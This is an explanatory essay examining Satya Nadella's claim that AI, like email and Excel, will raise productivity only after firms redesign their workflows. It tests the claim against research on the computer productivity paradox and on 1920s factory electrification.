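# Satya Nadella's comparison of AI with email and Excel, and what past technologies say about how fast AI will raise productivity

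## What Nadella said about forecasting, and how he has used the argument since

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues that artificial intelligence will change office work much as email and spreadsheets did. In his view, a company gains little from a new tool until it changes how its people work, which takes time. His example is the corporate forecast, a large firm's quarterly estimate of future business.

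If Nadella is right, offices could have very capable AI for years before it shows up in the figures for economic growth. Economists have made a similar argument about factories that switched from steam to electric motors, and about office computers, which spread through the 1970s and 1980s while measured productivity grew weakly. Nadella mentions neither debate in the interview that contains the forecasting example.

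### The forecasting story

In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how fast companies would deploy AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. He asked whether compliance rules and other bottlenecks would hold the agents up even if they already worked and could do a remote employee's job. Nadella expected "a real challenge", because "the real issue is change management or process change". He then described how a multinational like Microsoft made forecasts before it had PCs, email and spreadsheets.

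In Nadella's account, faxes went around the company, then someone wrote an inter-office memo from them, which also went around, and people entered their numbers. Eventually a forecast came out, "maybe just in time for the next quarter". Once email and Excel arrived, someone emailed everyone a spreadsheet, colleagues edited it, and the result was the forecast.

Nadella calls the thing that people pass around and edit the *work artifact*. In the forecasting example, it changed from a memo to a spreadsheet. The *workflow* is the order of steps and handovers in the work. It changed too, since nobody had to turn a pile of faxes into a memo any more. *Workflow redesign* means changing those steps, and who does them, to suit a new tool. This is what Nadella means by change management or process change.

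The story is short, but it holds three claims that need different kinds of evidence:

- **A historical claim.** The artifact and the workflow of forecasting changed together when spreadsheets and email arrived. Records of how companies actually forecast could confirm or correct this.
- **A causal claim.** The gain came from that joint change. Imagine a firm that bought email and used it to send the same memo to the same people in the same order. On Nadella's view it would have gained rather little.
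- **A prediction.** AI in "knowledge work", meaning office work whose material is information, needs the same kind of change, and the change will be slow.

Nadella offers the story as an analogy and gives no date, firm-level figures or measure of the hours saved. His prediction is even less specific. He says twice that the change will take time but never says how much, so the prediction would be consistent with either five or twenty disappointing years.

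### Some terms from economics

Economists use the term *diffusion lag* for the time between a technology becoming usable and its effect showing up in productivity. The lag can be long even when people buy the technology quickly, because a firm can own a tool for years without reorganising its work around it.

Long lags are most often associated with a *general-purpose technology*, which improves over time, is used across many industries and prompts further inventions. Electricity and the computer are standard examples. Such a technology usually needs *complementary investment*, meaning spending on training, reorganisation, buildings or software, before it raises productivity. In Nadella's forecasting example, this would include teaching managers to use Excel and agreeing on one template for every country.

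Productivity has two common measures. *Labour productivity* is output per worker or per hour worked. *Total factor productivity* is output relative to labour and capital together, capital being things like machines, buildings and software. A standard sum connects them:

growth in output per hour = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + growth in total factor productivity

Suppose capital earns a third of all income, and a firm's output per hour rises 5 percent in a year when its equipment per hour worked rises 6 percent. The extra equipment accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points. The other 3 are total factor productivity, which means more output from the same people and machines. Most of the gain from a better workflow shows up in this remainder. Errors in the data do too, which is one reason economists argue about it so much.

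### Copilot and Lean

As evidence that AI is already changing workflows, Nadella described how he had prepared for the interview. He asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, what to read before talking to Patel about two new pieces of Microsoft research. Copilot found the two papers in the journal *Nature*, summarised the material and, at his request, turned it into a podcast of two people chatting. He then put the result into Pages, a shared document inside Copilot, and sent it to colleagues. Nadella summarised the new workflow as "I think with AI and work with my colleagues".

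This example has a new artifact and a new order of steps, but it is one executive doing one task, with no before-and-after comparison. Another example from the same interview is probably more typical of what offices do with AI. A doctor uses Copilot to draft the agenda for a tumour board, the meeting where specialists discuss cancer cases, then to transcribe the meeting, and afterwards to make teaching slides from it. Nadella says AI is reshaping this workflow. But unlike in the forecasting story, where a whole step disappeared, the agenda, the meeting and the slides all remain, in the same order, and the software takes over the clerical part of each.

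Nadella also compared the coming change in offices to Lean manufacturing, which grew out of Toyota's car factories in Japan. In Lean, managers and workers follow a product through every stage from raw material to delivery, remove whatever adds nothing for the customer, such as waiting, surplus stock or repairs to faulty parts, and then repeat the process. Nadella described the method as "reduce waste and increase value" and called the office version "Lean for knowledge work".

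Lean fits Nadella's prediction better than the spreadsheet does, because it took years of deliberate effort by management, which is what he expects of AI. In the forecasting story, one employee tries a shortcut and it catches on, which doesn't sound slow or hard. But lean is mainly a way of organising work, and a factory can gain from it without buying much new machinery. If a company adopts AI and reorganises its work at the same time, some of the gain may come from the reorganisation and would have been available without AI. Anyone testing the causal claim has to separate the two effects.

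### Ten percent growth, the courts and wages

Nadella said the real benchmark for AI was the world economy growing at 10 percent. He dismissed AI companies' announcements of progress towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a person can) as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Patel calculated that 10 percent growth would add $10 trillion of output a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion. An economy growing at that rate doubles in a little over seven years, compared with about 35 years at 2 percent.

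Nadella's numbers were rough. He said "I'm not an economist", and also mentioned growth of 7 percent, and 5 percent after inflation for the developed world. He put current growth in rich countries at 2 percent, or zero after inflation, but 2 percent is about the rate after inflation. Output is still a sensible test, and a severe one, because hours worked grow slowly in rich countries, so nearly all of any such jump would have to come from labour productivity.

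Nadella's test is also hard to reconcile with the analogy. The American economy grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the 1980s and 1990s, when offices were adopting spreadsheets and email, so a technology that only matched their success would fall far short of the test. The forecasting story can support a claim about how the gains arrive, but it gives no reason to expect gains as large as the test requires.

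Later in the interview, Nadella called the law "the one biggest rate limiter." Legal systems assume that humans own property, hold rights and bear liability, so a company can't deploy an AI system unless some person or firm answers for what it does. A company that had redesigned its forecasting perfectly could still need a human to sign the forecast. This constraint is separate from change management, and Nadella doesn't rank the two.

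The remaining limit is political. Citing the economist David Autor, Nadella referred to labour's share of income, about 60 percent, and argued that a democracy can't remain stable if only capital earns a return. He returned to the point in November 2026, saying that with only capital and no labour, "that's not an economy" (quoted from The Verge in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now*, 2026).

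### From 70 years to 20

Nadella came closest to giving a number in November 2025, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, joined the interview and suggested that each technological revolution had spread through the economy faster than the one before. Nadella partly agreed. He said that growth in the Industrial Revolution appeared only "after 70 years of diffusion", and that even if AI spreads quickly, the work, the work artifact and the workflow all have to change before growth follows.

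Nadella then estimated that what took 70 years, "maybe 150 years", might take 20 or 25 this time. A moment later he said the Industrial Revolution had lasted 200 years and that he "would love" to see it squeezed into 20, "if we're lucky". This is hard to call a forecast, because he gave no method for getting from 70 or 200 years to 20, and part of it is plainly a hope. But it does give a rough timescale, since 20 to 25 years from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would put the growth in the 2040s.

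Nadella retold the forecasting story on the *All-In* podcast, and in January 2026 he made the argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet is a challenge to the Fortune 500* (Angelo, 2026) reported that he told Larry Fink, head of the investment firm BlackRock, that leaders must change the workflow along with the technology. Nadella said that in most companies information trickles up through departments and specialists, and that AI flattens this flow, so the structure has to change too. Large firms keep an edge in relationships, data and know-how, he said, but they "will be stuck" unless they turn it into "a new production function".

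In economics, a production function relates a firm's inputs to its output. A new one that yields more from the same inputs raises total factor productivity, so the remark restates the causal claim in economic language. Nadella also said that new firms can build their workflows around AI from the start, while old ones must first take apart the workflows they have. If so, small and young companies should see gains earlier, which can be tested.

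### Microsoft as its own test case

By late 2026 Nadella had an example of very fast change in programming. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*, reported Nadella's view that the IDE faded within six months of the arrival of Claude Code, an AI coding agent from Anthropic. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is the program in which developers write and test code, so this was a change in both artifact and workflow. Programming may be a special case, since developers are used to changing their own tools and can often check the output by running it. Still, the example is evidence against the view that workflow redesign must take decades.

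On 18 November 2026, at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit, Nadella held up the team behind Cowork, the AI agent in Microsoft's office programs, as a model for the rest of the company. *Microsoft’s 11-developer Cowork team is CEO Satya Nadella’s template* (Arshad, 2026) describes how the team's 11 developers direct AI agents that do most of the work. "They build a software factory that builds the product", Nadella said.

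That is full workflow redesign, because the developers' own job has changed. It is less clear how much this proves, because Nadella gave no figure for what a conventional team would have needed. Some of the work behind Cowork also happened outside the team of 11. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, from June 2026, Nadella confirmed that Microsoft had first launched Cowork on the basis of Anthropic's product of the same name.

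The wider company is changing less evenly. In October 2026 Microsoft offered about 60,000 employees, roughly a quarter of its staff, money to leave voluntarily, though it expected fewer than 5 percent of them to accept. Arshad reports that Nadella admitted not every part of Microsoft had "got the memo" about AI, and suggested that people who felt stuck in their teams could leave. Microsoft makes the tools, and Nadella has been urging workflow redesign for years. If Microsoft still finds the change hard, the prediction of a slow process looks more plausible for everyone else.

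Nadella (2026) gives the latest version of the argument in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, an essay of 6 December 2026. He distinguishes building intelligence from building *with* it, and says that for much everyday office work "the models are already plenty capable". He argues that many existing workflows were built around the limits of human time, attention and organisational capacity. Automating them would therefore be "only the beginning", and companies should start from the outcome they want and rethink the workflow.

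The essay's main worked example covers only that beginning. Unilever, the consumer goods company, built a system with Microsoft to process trade claims. It started with a leading AI model, then tuned cheaper ones until they did about as well on the same test at a fraction of the cost. This saves money on an existing task, but the redesign is still to come. The remark about capability matters for the timing because, if the models are already good enough for much office work, the diffusion lag for that work has started, and Nadella can't explain slow results there by saying that better models are on the way.

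### Microsoft's stake in the argument

Microsoft sells Excel, its email program Outlook, and Copilot. Nadella told Stratechery that the company is concentrating its AI agents on knowledge work, coding and security, and that it will charge both per user and by usage. According to InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026), Microsoft presented Copilot as the operating system for work at its Ignite conference in November 2026.

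Nadella has also used the argument with investors. On an earnings call in April 2024, ten months before the forecasting story, an analyst asked when revenue from AI would catch up with the billions Microsoft was spending on it. Jones (2024), in *Satya Nadella says Microsoft’s AI payoff hinges on other companies*, reports that Nadella said it depended on customers, who would have to simplify and automate their processes and change their culture, as they had when personal computers took off in the 1990s.

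This belief is convenient for a seller. It lets the seller tell customers who see no benefit from Copilot to reorganise, when they could instead cancel their subscriptions, and tell investors who see no return that it takes time. As long as nobody says how much time, no bad result can count against the product.

Nadella's commercial interest makes his word weaker evidence for the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. He sees inside a great many companies, and a salesman free to choose his message would be unlikely to pick "this will be slow and difficult". He also conceded to Stratechery that customers won't keep using AI that creates no value for them. The claim still needs evidence from other sources, and that evidence could count against it. If firms that bought a new tool and left their workflows alone gained as much as firms that redesigned theirs, the causal claim would be wrong,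 whether or not his story about the faxes is accurate.

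## Spreadsheets, email and the productivity paradox

The office changes that Nadella describes as a single step, from faxes and memos to spreadsheets and email, took about fifteen years and came in a different order.

Dan Bricklin had the idea for the electronic spreadsheet in the spring of 1978, in a finance course at Harvard Business School. According to *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Levy, 1984), students had to project the financial effects of one company buying another. They worked on large paper ledger sheets, and if one monthly expense changed, they had to recalculate everything that depended on it. Bricklin and a programmer friend, Bob Frankston, released VisiCalc for the Apple personal computer in late 1979. Lotus 1-2-3 followed in 1983, and Microsoft released Excel for the Macintosh in 1985 and for Windows in 1987.

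Fax technology is much older than spreadsheets or email, but fax machines only became ordinary office equipment in the second half of the 1980s. Some large companies had internal email by then, though most office workers got it in the 1990s. So "faxes first, then spreadsheets and email" simplifies changes that overlapped. Many offices must have had a spreadsheet before a fax machine, and for most of the 1980s a typical firm could calculate a forecast electronically but had to circulate it on paper.

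Before VisiCalc, large companies ran financial models on mainframe computers, which specialists in a data-processing department looked after. Bricklin recalled in Quartz's *Dan Bricklin invented the spreadsheet—but don’t hold that against him* that many people were already writing forecasting software with rows, columns and formulas. VisiCalc was easier to use, and Bricklin saw it as competing with calculations on the back of an envelope.

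### A faster calculation and a faster forecast

Levy interviewed Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses. Before spreadsheet software, if a client asked what would happen at an interest rate of 18 percent instead of 15, Jackson had to redo the whole sheet with a pencil and a hand calculator. He told Levy that a job that used to take 20 hours now took 15 minutes.

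That is 80 times faster, and Jackson got the improvement without reorganising a company. This counts against a strong version of Nadella's causal claim, that a new tool does little until the workflow changes. But recalculation was most of the job Jackson described, and it is only a small part of a corporate forecast, because most of the time there is spent waiting for other people.

Suppose a company's forecast needs three rounds of revision, and each round takes 8 working days. Managers spend 2 days working out their numbers, a clerk spends 2 days retyping them, and memos spend 4 days in the internal post and in-trays. The forecast takes 24 days in total. A machine that halves the retyping time would cut each round to 7 days and the forecast to 21. If everyone edited the numbers in one shared file instead, there would be no retyping or memos, so each round would take 2 days and the forecast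 6.

The faster machine saves 3 days and the redesign saves 18, which is Nadella's point. But a company in 1984 couldn't have redesigned the process this way, because it had no easy way to share the file and many of its managers had no computer to open it on. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, and 37 percent in 1989. Levy heard about an accountant who finished a rush job in an hour or two with a spreadsheet, left it on the desk for two days, then sent it to the client by courier and won praise for working overtime. Part of the delay in getting value from spreadsheets was therefore spent waiting for networks and email, which has little to do with change management.

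The 18 days are also calendar days, and nobody is working on a memo while it sits in an in-tray. The company gets its forecast 18 days sooner but saves only 6 days of a clerk's paid work. Saving those 6 days raises labour productivity. Getting the forecast earlier raises it further only if that leads to better decisions, such as making fewer products that nobody buys.

Firms may use the labour that spreadsheets save to make more forecasts. Levy found executives who had once accepted quarterly updates but now wanted them monthly, weekly or daily. Frankston said that people used to take a guess, and "now they feel obligated to run the numbers". A firm that makes more forecasts but sells the same amount has not become more productive, at least as statisticians measure it.

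Some of the forecasts were also wrong. Levy cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from August 1984 about a Texas oil and gas company that fired several executives after errors in a spreadsheet model caused it to lose millions of dollars on an acquisition. Mitch Kapor, the chairman of Lotus, told Levy that you can't know the rules behind a spreadsheet's results "unless somebody tells you". Many people can therefore use a wrong formula without noticing, and sharing the file spreads the error faster than a memo would.

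Some workflows changed quickly. At Connecticut Mutual, a life insurance company, the chief financial officer couldn't get certain information from the company's experts, so the officer took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend, produced the information, and showed it to them on Monday. By the following week the experts were all learning VisiCalc. Levy's sources were mostly enthusiasts, and some of them worked for Lotus, so the essay is better evidence of what was possible in 1984 than of what was normal. Over the following decades, the United States employed fewer bookkeeping clerks and more accountants and financial analysts, though spreadsheets were only one reason.

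### Solow's remark

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Solow had devised the growth accounting method that separates total factor productivity from the effect of extra equipment, so economists took the remark seriously. The *productivity paradox* is that American labour productivity growth fell from more than 3 percent a year in the 1960s to roughly 1 percent a year in the 1980s, although the country's computing capacity had risen about a hundredfold since 1970.

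Early research mostly supported Solow's view. *Beyond Computation*, a review of the evidence by Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), describes Stephen Roach's work on the American service sector. Between 1977 and 1989, investment in computers per white-collar worker rose by several hundred percent, but measured output per worker barely changed. In manufacturing, Catherine Morrison and Ernst Berndt found that an extra dollar spent on high-tech equipment, mainly computers, brought in less than a dollar. In many industries, this supposedly labour-saving equipment was associated with a need for more labour.

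Computers probably didn't cause the slowdown, however. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the start of the computer era to 1971, when Intel produced the first microprocessor, and note that productivity growth had begun to decline more than a decade earlier. Uneven adoption partly explains why computers did so little to offset that decline. By 1975, computers and software made up more than 5 percent of the capital stock in about six of the 62 industries in their study, while some industries made no serious use of them until after 1985.

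After 1995, American productivity growth picked up sharply and stayed strong for about ten years. The diffusion lag was 16 years if counted from VisiCalc and 24 if counted from the microprocessor. Edquist and Henrekson (2006), in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth*, count from the original invention and get 40 to 50 years for computing, about the same as for electricity. For steam they get about 140 years, or 90 if counted from James Watt's engine. Nadella's guess of 20 to 25 years for AI therefore fits the history of computing if ChatGPT corresponds to the microprocessor or the spreadsheet, and not to the first computers of the 1940s.

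It is less clear that office work produced the acceleration. Computer makers were improving their products very quickly, which raises national productivity even if buyers never use the machines. Edquist and Henrekson say that outside the United States the faster growth may have been confined to the industries that produced the new technology. National figures are a poor way to settle this, so economists studied individual firms instead.

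### What happened inside firms

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, used data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They took the growth of each firm's output and subtracted the growth that its extra workers and ordinary equipment would explain. They then tested whether the remainder was larger in firms that had added more computers, using changes over one year and over longer periods of up to seven years.

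Over one year, computers earned a normal return, roughly paying for themselves. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the increase to complementary investment during those years, as firms retrain people, move decisions to different staff and change procedures. If they are right, part of the larger return pays for this reorganisation and isn't profit on the computers.

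This is the best evidence for a lag of the kind Nadella describes, because the lag appears inside the same firms over time, but it has weaknesses. In the main test in their April 2000 draft of *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt infer reorganisation from the rising returns rather than observing it. Counts of a firm's computers also contain mistakes, which matter more when the true change is small, as it is over a single year. That alone would make the one-year return look too low. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt applied a statistical correction for such mistakes and other problems, the estimates for one to three years rose and the longer ones stayed about the same. So part of the contrast between short and long periods may come from errors in the data.

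As another check, they repeated the test with spending on research and development, which might also grow in firms that are doing well for other reasons. Its measured effect didn't rise over longer periods, so the pattern seems particular to computers.

The sample is poorly suited to studying office work. Of the roughly 600 firms in the draft, 57 percent were manufacturers. Most banks and insurers, whose work is mostly paperwork, were missing because they didn't report the necessary figures. The count of computers also left out software.

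Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, tested whether computers, reorganised work, and new products and services are complements, meaning that each is worth more to a firm that also has the others. If so, firms that have a lot of one should tend to have a lot of the others, and firms that combine them should produce more than the sum of the separate effects. They found both patterns in data on individual firms.

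This supports Nadella's causal claim more directly than rising returns do, but it doesn't prove the claim, because nobody assigned firms at random to reorganise. Good management might be the reason a company buys good computers, organises its staff sensibly and launches successful products.

New equipment can disappoint when people keep working in the old way. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* retells the case of "MacroMed", a pseudonym for a large maker of medical products, which bought computer-controlled machines so that it could switch quickly between products. It also changed the pay system and gave workers more authority. When the results were disappointing, an investigation found that workers on the line had kept their old habits, which the new machines were flexible enough to allow. One worker sincerely explained that, to be productive, workers should keep a machine running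 and switch products as rarely as possible. That had been good advice with the old equipment, but with the new machines it produced piles of half-finished stock.

MacroMed eventually put the equipment in a new plant with a handpicked group of young employees who knew little of the old methods. Productivity rose so much that management had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in. This is only one factory, but it fits Nadella's remark that new firms have an advantage because they have no old workflows to undo. It also suggests that "change management" is harder than the forecasting story implies, since MacroMed's managers had planned and announced the redesign, and it still failed the first time.

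### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising takes time and money, but the statistics usually don't count that spending as investment. When a company buys a machine, national accountants record an investment and count the machine as part of the economy's output, but when it pays its own staff to spend a year rearranging departments, they usually record only the wages.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It moves 10 of them off production for two years to redesign how the firm works. Measured output falls to 90 units a year, while the firm still employs 100 people. When the redesign is finished, all 100 go back to production and make 115 units a year. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by 28 percent.

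If the redesign is counted as output worth 10 units a year, the firm produced 100 units in each of the two years, so there was no dip, and the later rise is 15 percent. The official figures understated productivity growth at first and then overstated it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) named the pattern after the letter in *The Productivity J-Curve*.

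*The Productivity J-Curve* applies the idea to American data and estimates that total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official measure by the end of 2017, once hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software is included. The 2018 working paper version puts the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004 and finds a stronger effect for software than for hardware. Between those two dates, the official figures would have missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, which is meaningful but not enough to turn a weak decade into a boom.

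The J-curve offers a mechanism for Nadella's prediction, but like the prediction, it is hard to test early. For two years, a department redesigning its work looks the same in the accounts as one wasting its time. Economists have to estimate how much of the missing output was investment and how much was waste, and only a later rise in productivity can confirm their estimate.

### Crafts's objection

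The economic historian Nicholas Crafts thought there was much less to explain. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), he compared computing with steam and electricity at similar stages, using the same growth accounting for each. A technology's contribution to growth includes the growth in the equipment, weighted by the equipment's share of national income, and productivity gains in the industry that makes it. For electricity, Crafts also had an estimate of the wider gains in the factories that used it.

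The argument depends heavily on weighting the growth of each input by its share of national income. From 1974 to 1990 the stock of computer hardware in the United States grew by 28.8 percent a year, but hardware earned only about 1 percent of national income, so it added only about 0.29 percentage points a year to growth. Software, communications equipment and the efficiency of the computer industry brought the total to 0.69 percentage points.

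| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain | 1800–1830 | 0.01 |
| Steam including railways, Britain | 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
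| Computing and communications, United States | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

On these figures, by the time Solow made the remark, computing had already contributed far more than steam did in its first 70 years, and at least as much as electricity did over a comparable period. Crafts concluded that the paradox came largely from "unrealistic expectations".

The comparison slightly overstates computing's contribution relative to those of steam and electricity. Statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that is twice as fast at the same price counts as more equipment, but nobody has done this for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimated that without the adjustment, computing's contribution before 1995 would be fairly similar to electricity's, though still much larger than steam's.

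If Crafts is right, weak national growth in the early years of a technology is little evidence that companies are using it badly, because the equipment is too small a part of the economy to move the total much. Crafts's arithmetic is enough to explain the weak growth, but Nadella's explanation is needed for why returns should keep rising for years inside firms that already have the computers. Both explanations can be true, and the firm-level results give some reason to think they are.

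Crafts also allowed that there might be a smaller paradox. Through the early 1990s, there was little sign that computers raised total factor productivity in the industries that used them, where gains from better workflows ought to appear. Total factor productivity outside the computer-making industries added about 0.5 percentage points a year to growth from 1974 to 1995, and about 1.1 from 1996 to 2000. Crafts thought that a significant part of the increase might come from reorganised work, but the boom of those years made it hard to tell. Electricity had a much clearer effect of this kind in the 1920s, when factories reorganised around electric motors. Crafts estimated that without this effect, electricity would have contributed about 0.3 percentage points a year in that decade instead of nearly 1.

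## Electric motors in American factories, 1900 to 1930

Electric motors first drove machinery in American factories in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity didn't grow rapidly until the 1920s. In his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. He argued that factory owners kept their steam-powered plants for as long as the plants worked, and that the large gains came only once companies built factories around the electric motor.

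*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's figures for 1900, nearly 20 years after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Motors then supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines, and 3 percent of homes had electric light. It would have been too early to judge electricity by that year's productivity figures, and David thought economists were judging computers too early as well. But in *Computer and Dynamo* he also stressed that such transitions depend on particular events and decisions, so the delay for motors does not predict how long computers or AI will take.

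### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these "line shafts" to the machines. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineers' reports from the time to describe how this constrained a factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running. If a line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped until someone repaired the shaft.

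At first, factory owners replaced only the steam engine, much as an office might use email to send the same memo to the same people. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new electric motors stood in the basement near the old steam engines and turned the same shafts. One of them drove 1,200 looms.

During the 1890s some manufacturers began using *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. They could stop one group without stopping the rest, and put related machines together in one workshop. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so this saved less than 1 percent of that cost.

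With *unit drive*, each machine had its own motor, so factories could do without overhead shafts. Roofs no longer had to carry the shafts, so companies could build lighter, single-storey buildings. They could place machines in the order of production, run cranes overhead, and repair one machine while the others kept working. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same workers, machinery and floor space. Those reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so they probably overstate the typical gain.

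Unit drive was also expensive. Machines in a group rarely all need full power at once, so one shared motor can be fairly small, but a machine with its own motor needs one that can handle its heaviest load. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, which they had always built for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their products, and a textbook from 1928 still described the built-in motor as a trend. One shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

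### The surge of the 1920s

Devine's figures show how long electrification went on before productivity took off. The two productivity columns are indexes in which 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power driving factory machines | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
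| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

In the 20 years to 1919, electricity took over about half of factory power, but output per hour rose by only 28 percent. In the next ten years, electricity's share rose by another 25 percentage points, and output per hour rose by 72 percent. These uneven gains suggest that motors did not raise productivity as soon as factories installed them.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found the same break in total factor productivity. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Factories also began to need less capital per unit of output, as one would expect if they were getting rid of shafts and heavy buildings and moving materials through faster. The reduction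 was larger in industries that had electrified more.

David and Wright also give reasons for the delay besides slow reorganisation. Electrification gained momentum only after 1914 to 1917, when regional power companies' rates fell substantially. Before then, many manufacturers would have lost money by replacing steam or water-powered plants that still worked, so they often added motors to the old equipment instead. The 1920s were a good time to invest in new factories, which gave companies the chance to switch to unit drive.

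Labour was also becoming more expensive. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut the flow. After 1920, industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and fewer workers left their jobs. Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading at the same time. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electrification produced between a quarter and half of the growth in manufacturing total factor productivity in the 1920s, which would leave at least half to other causes.

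The break may also be less sharp than it looks, because the 1920s were a boom. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, separated the long-run trend in American output per worker from the business cycle. They found that trend growth rose between 1906 and 1924 and then stayed at the higher rate. By their dating, the improvement began when electricity still supplied less than a quarter of factory power, so the lag before productivity growth rose was shorter than David's account suggests. Britain and Japan, where electricity spread through production more slowly, accelerated later. Germany electrified too, but its trend growth didn't rise, perhaps because the First World War had set its industry back so badly.

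### Factories near hydropower

In *Powering Up Productivity* (2020), Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues argue that most factories were waiting for cheap electricity, and that those that had it changed quickly. Hydroelectric plants produced much cheaper power than most alternatives, but early power companies couldn't send it far affordably, so a factory's access to cheap electricity depended heavily on its location.

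Fiszbein and colleagues used census data from 1890 to 1940 on 142 industries in 134 mostly urban areas. They measured how much mechanical power each industry needed in 1890, before electricity spread, and checked whether each area had a large hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres. They then tested whether industries that needed a lot of power pulled further ahead of other industries in areas near hydropower than in those far from it.

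Suppose that near a hydroelectric plant, productivity rises by 30 percent in flour milling, which needs a lot of power, and by 15 percent in an industry that needs little. Far from any plant, the figures are 20 and 15 percent. The gap between the two industries is 15 points near the plant and 5 points far from it, so the method attributes the extra 10 points to cheap electricity. A good harbour near the plant can't explain the extra 10 points because it would help both industries there, and a better milling machine can't explain them because every flour mill in the country could buy one.

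By 1900, being near hydropower had raised output per worker by about 4 percent in industries with high power needs, relative to those with low needs. By 1920 the gain was about 11 percent, and it lasted until 1940. There was no such gap in 1880. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the same industries also had more capital per worker, a smaller share of middle-skilled workers such as craftsmen, and a larger share of low-skilled production workers.

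When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries nationwide, regardless of location, the gains appeared only in 1930, much as in David's account. The national average mixes a few factories that had cheap power with many that didn't. If electricity immediately raises output per worker by 10 percent, but only 5 percent of workers are in factories that have it, the national average rises by 0.5 percent. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity, and that reorganising production was a smaller problem.

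They cite a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, that ran on hydroelectric power from 1894 as an example of early adaptation. Its owners chose the most expensive bid, from General Electric, which hung 17 motors from the ceiling to drive groups of machines. The motors were at least six times more powerful than anything General Electric had built before. But the mill was new and had no old shafts to scrap, so it is weak evidence of how hard the change would have been for an existing factory.

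The evidence on productivity is stronger than the evidence on reorganisation. The data on occupations start in 1900, so they can't show whether the differences in the workforce existed before electricity arrived. They also can't show where the machines stood, and Devine thinks unit drive became common only after the First World War. The quick changes near hydropower were therefore probably less drastic than the rebuilding of factories in the 1920s. The productivity gains were concentrated in places with large firms. In places with small firms, cheap power led firms to produce more and hire more people, with no significant rise in output per worker until 1940.

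### Cotton mills in North Carolina

Damron used records of individual factories, which Fiszbein and colleagues didn't have. The records cover 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, when the share of mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 percent. Damron compared productivity changes in mills that electrified with those in mills that didn't over the same years. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent.

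Because the comparison is with each mill's own past, the gain can't simply reflect mills that had always been better run. But it could still come from new managers who bought motors and made other improvements at the same time.

The two gains are nearly the same size, so extra machinery and power explain little of the rise in output per worker. Damron also found no significant increase in night shifts or in the quality of the cloth and yarn, and infers that mills rearranged their machines so that materials flowed through faster. The records don't describe the layout of any mill.

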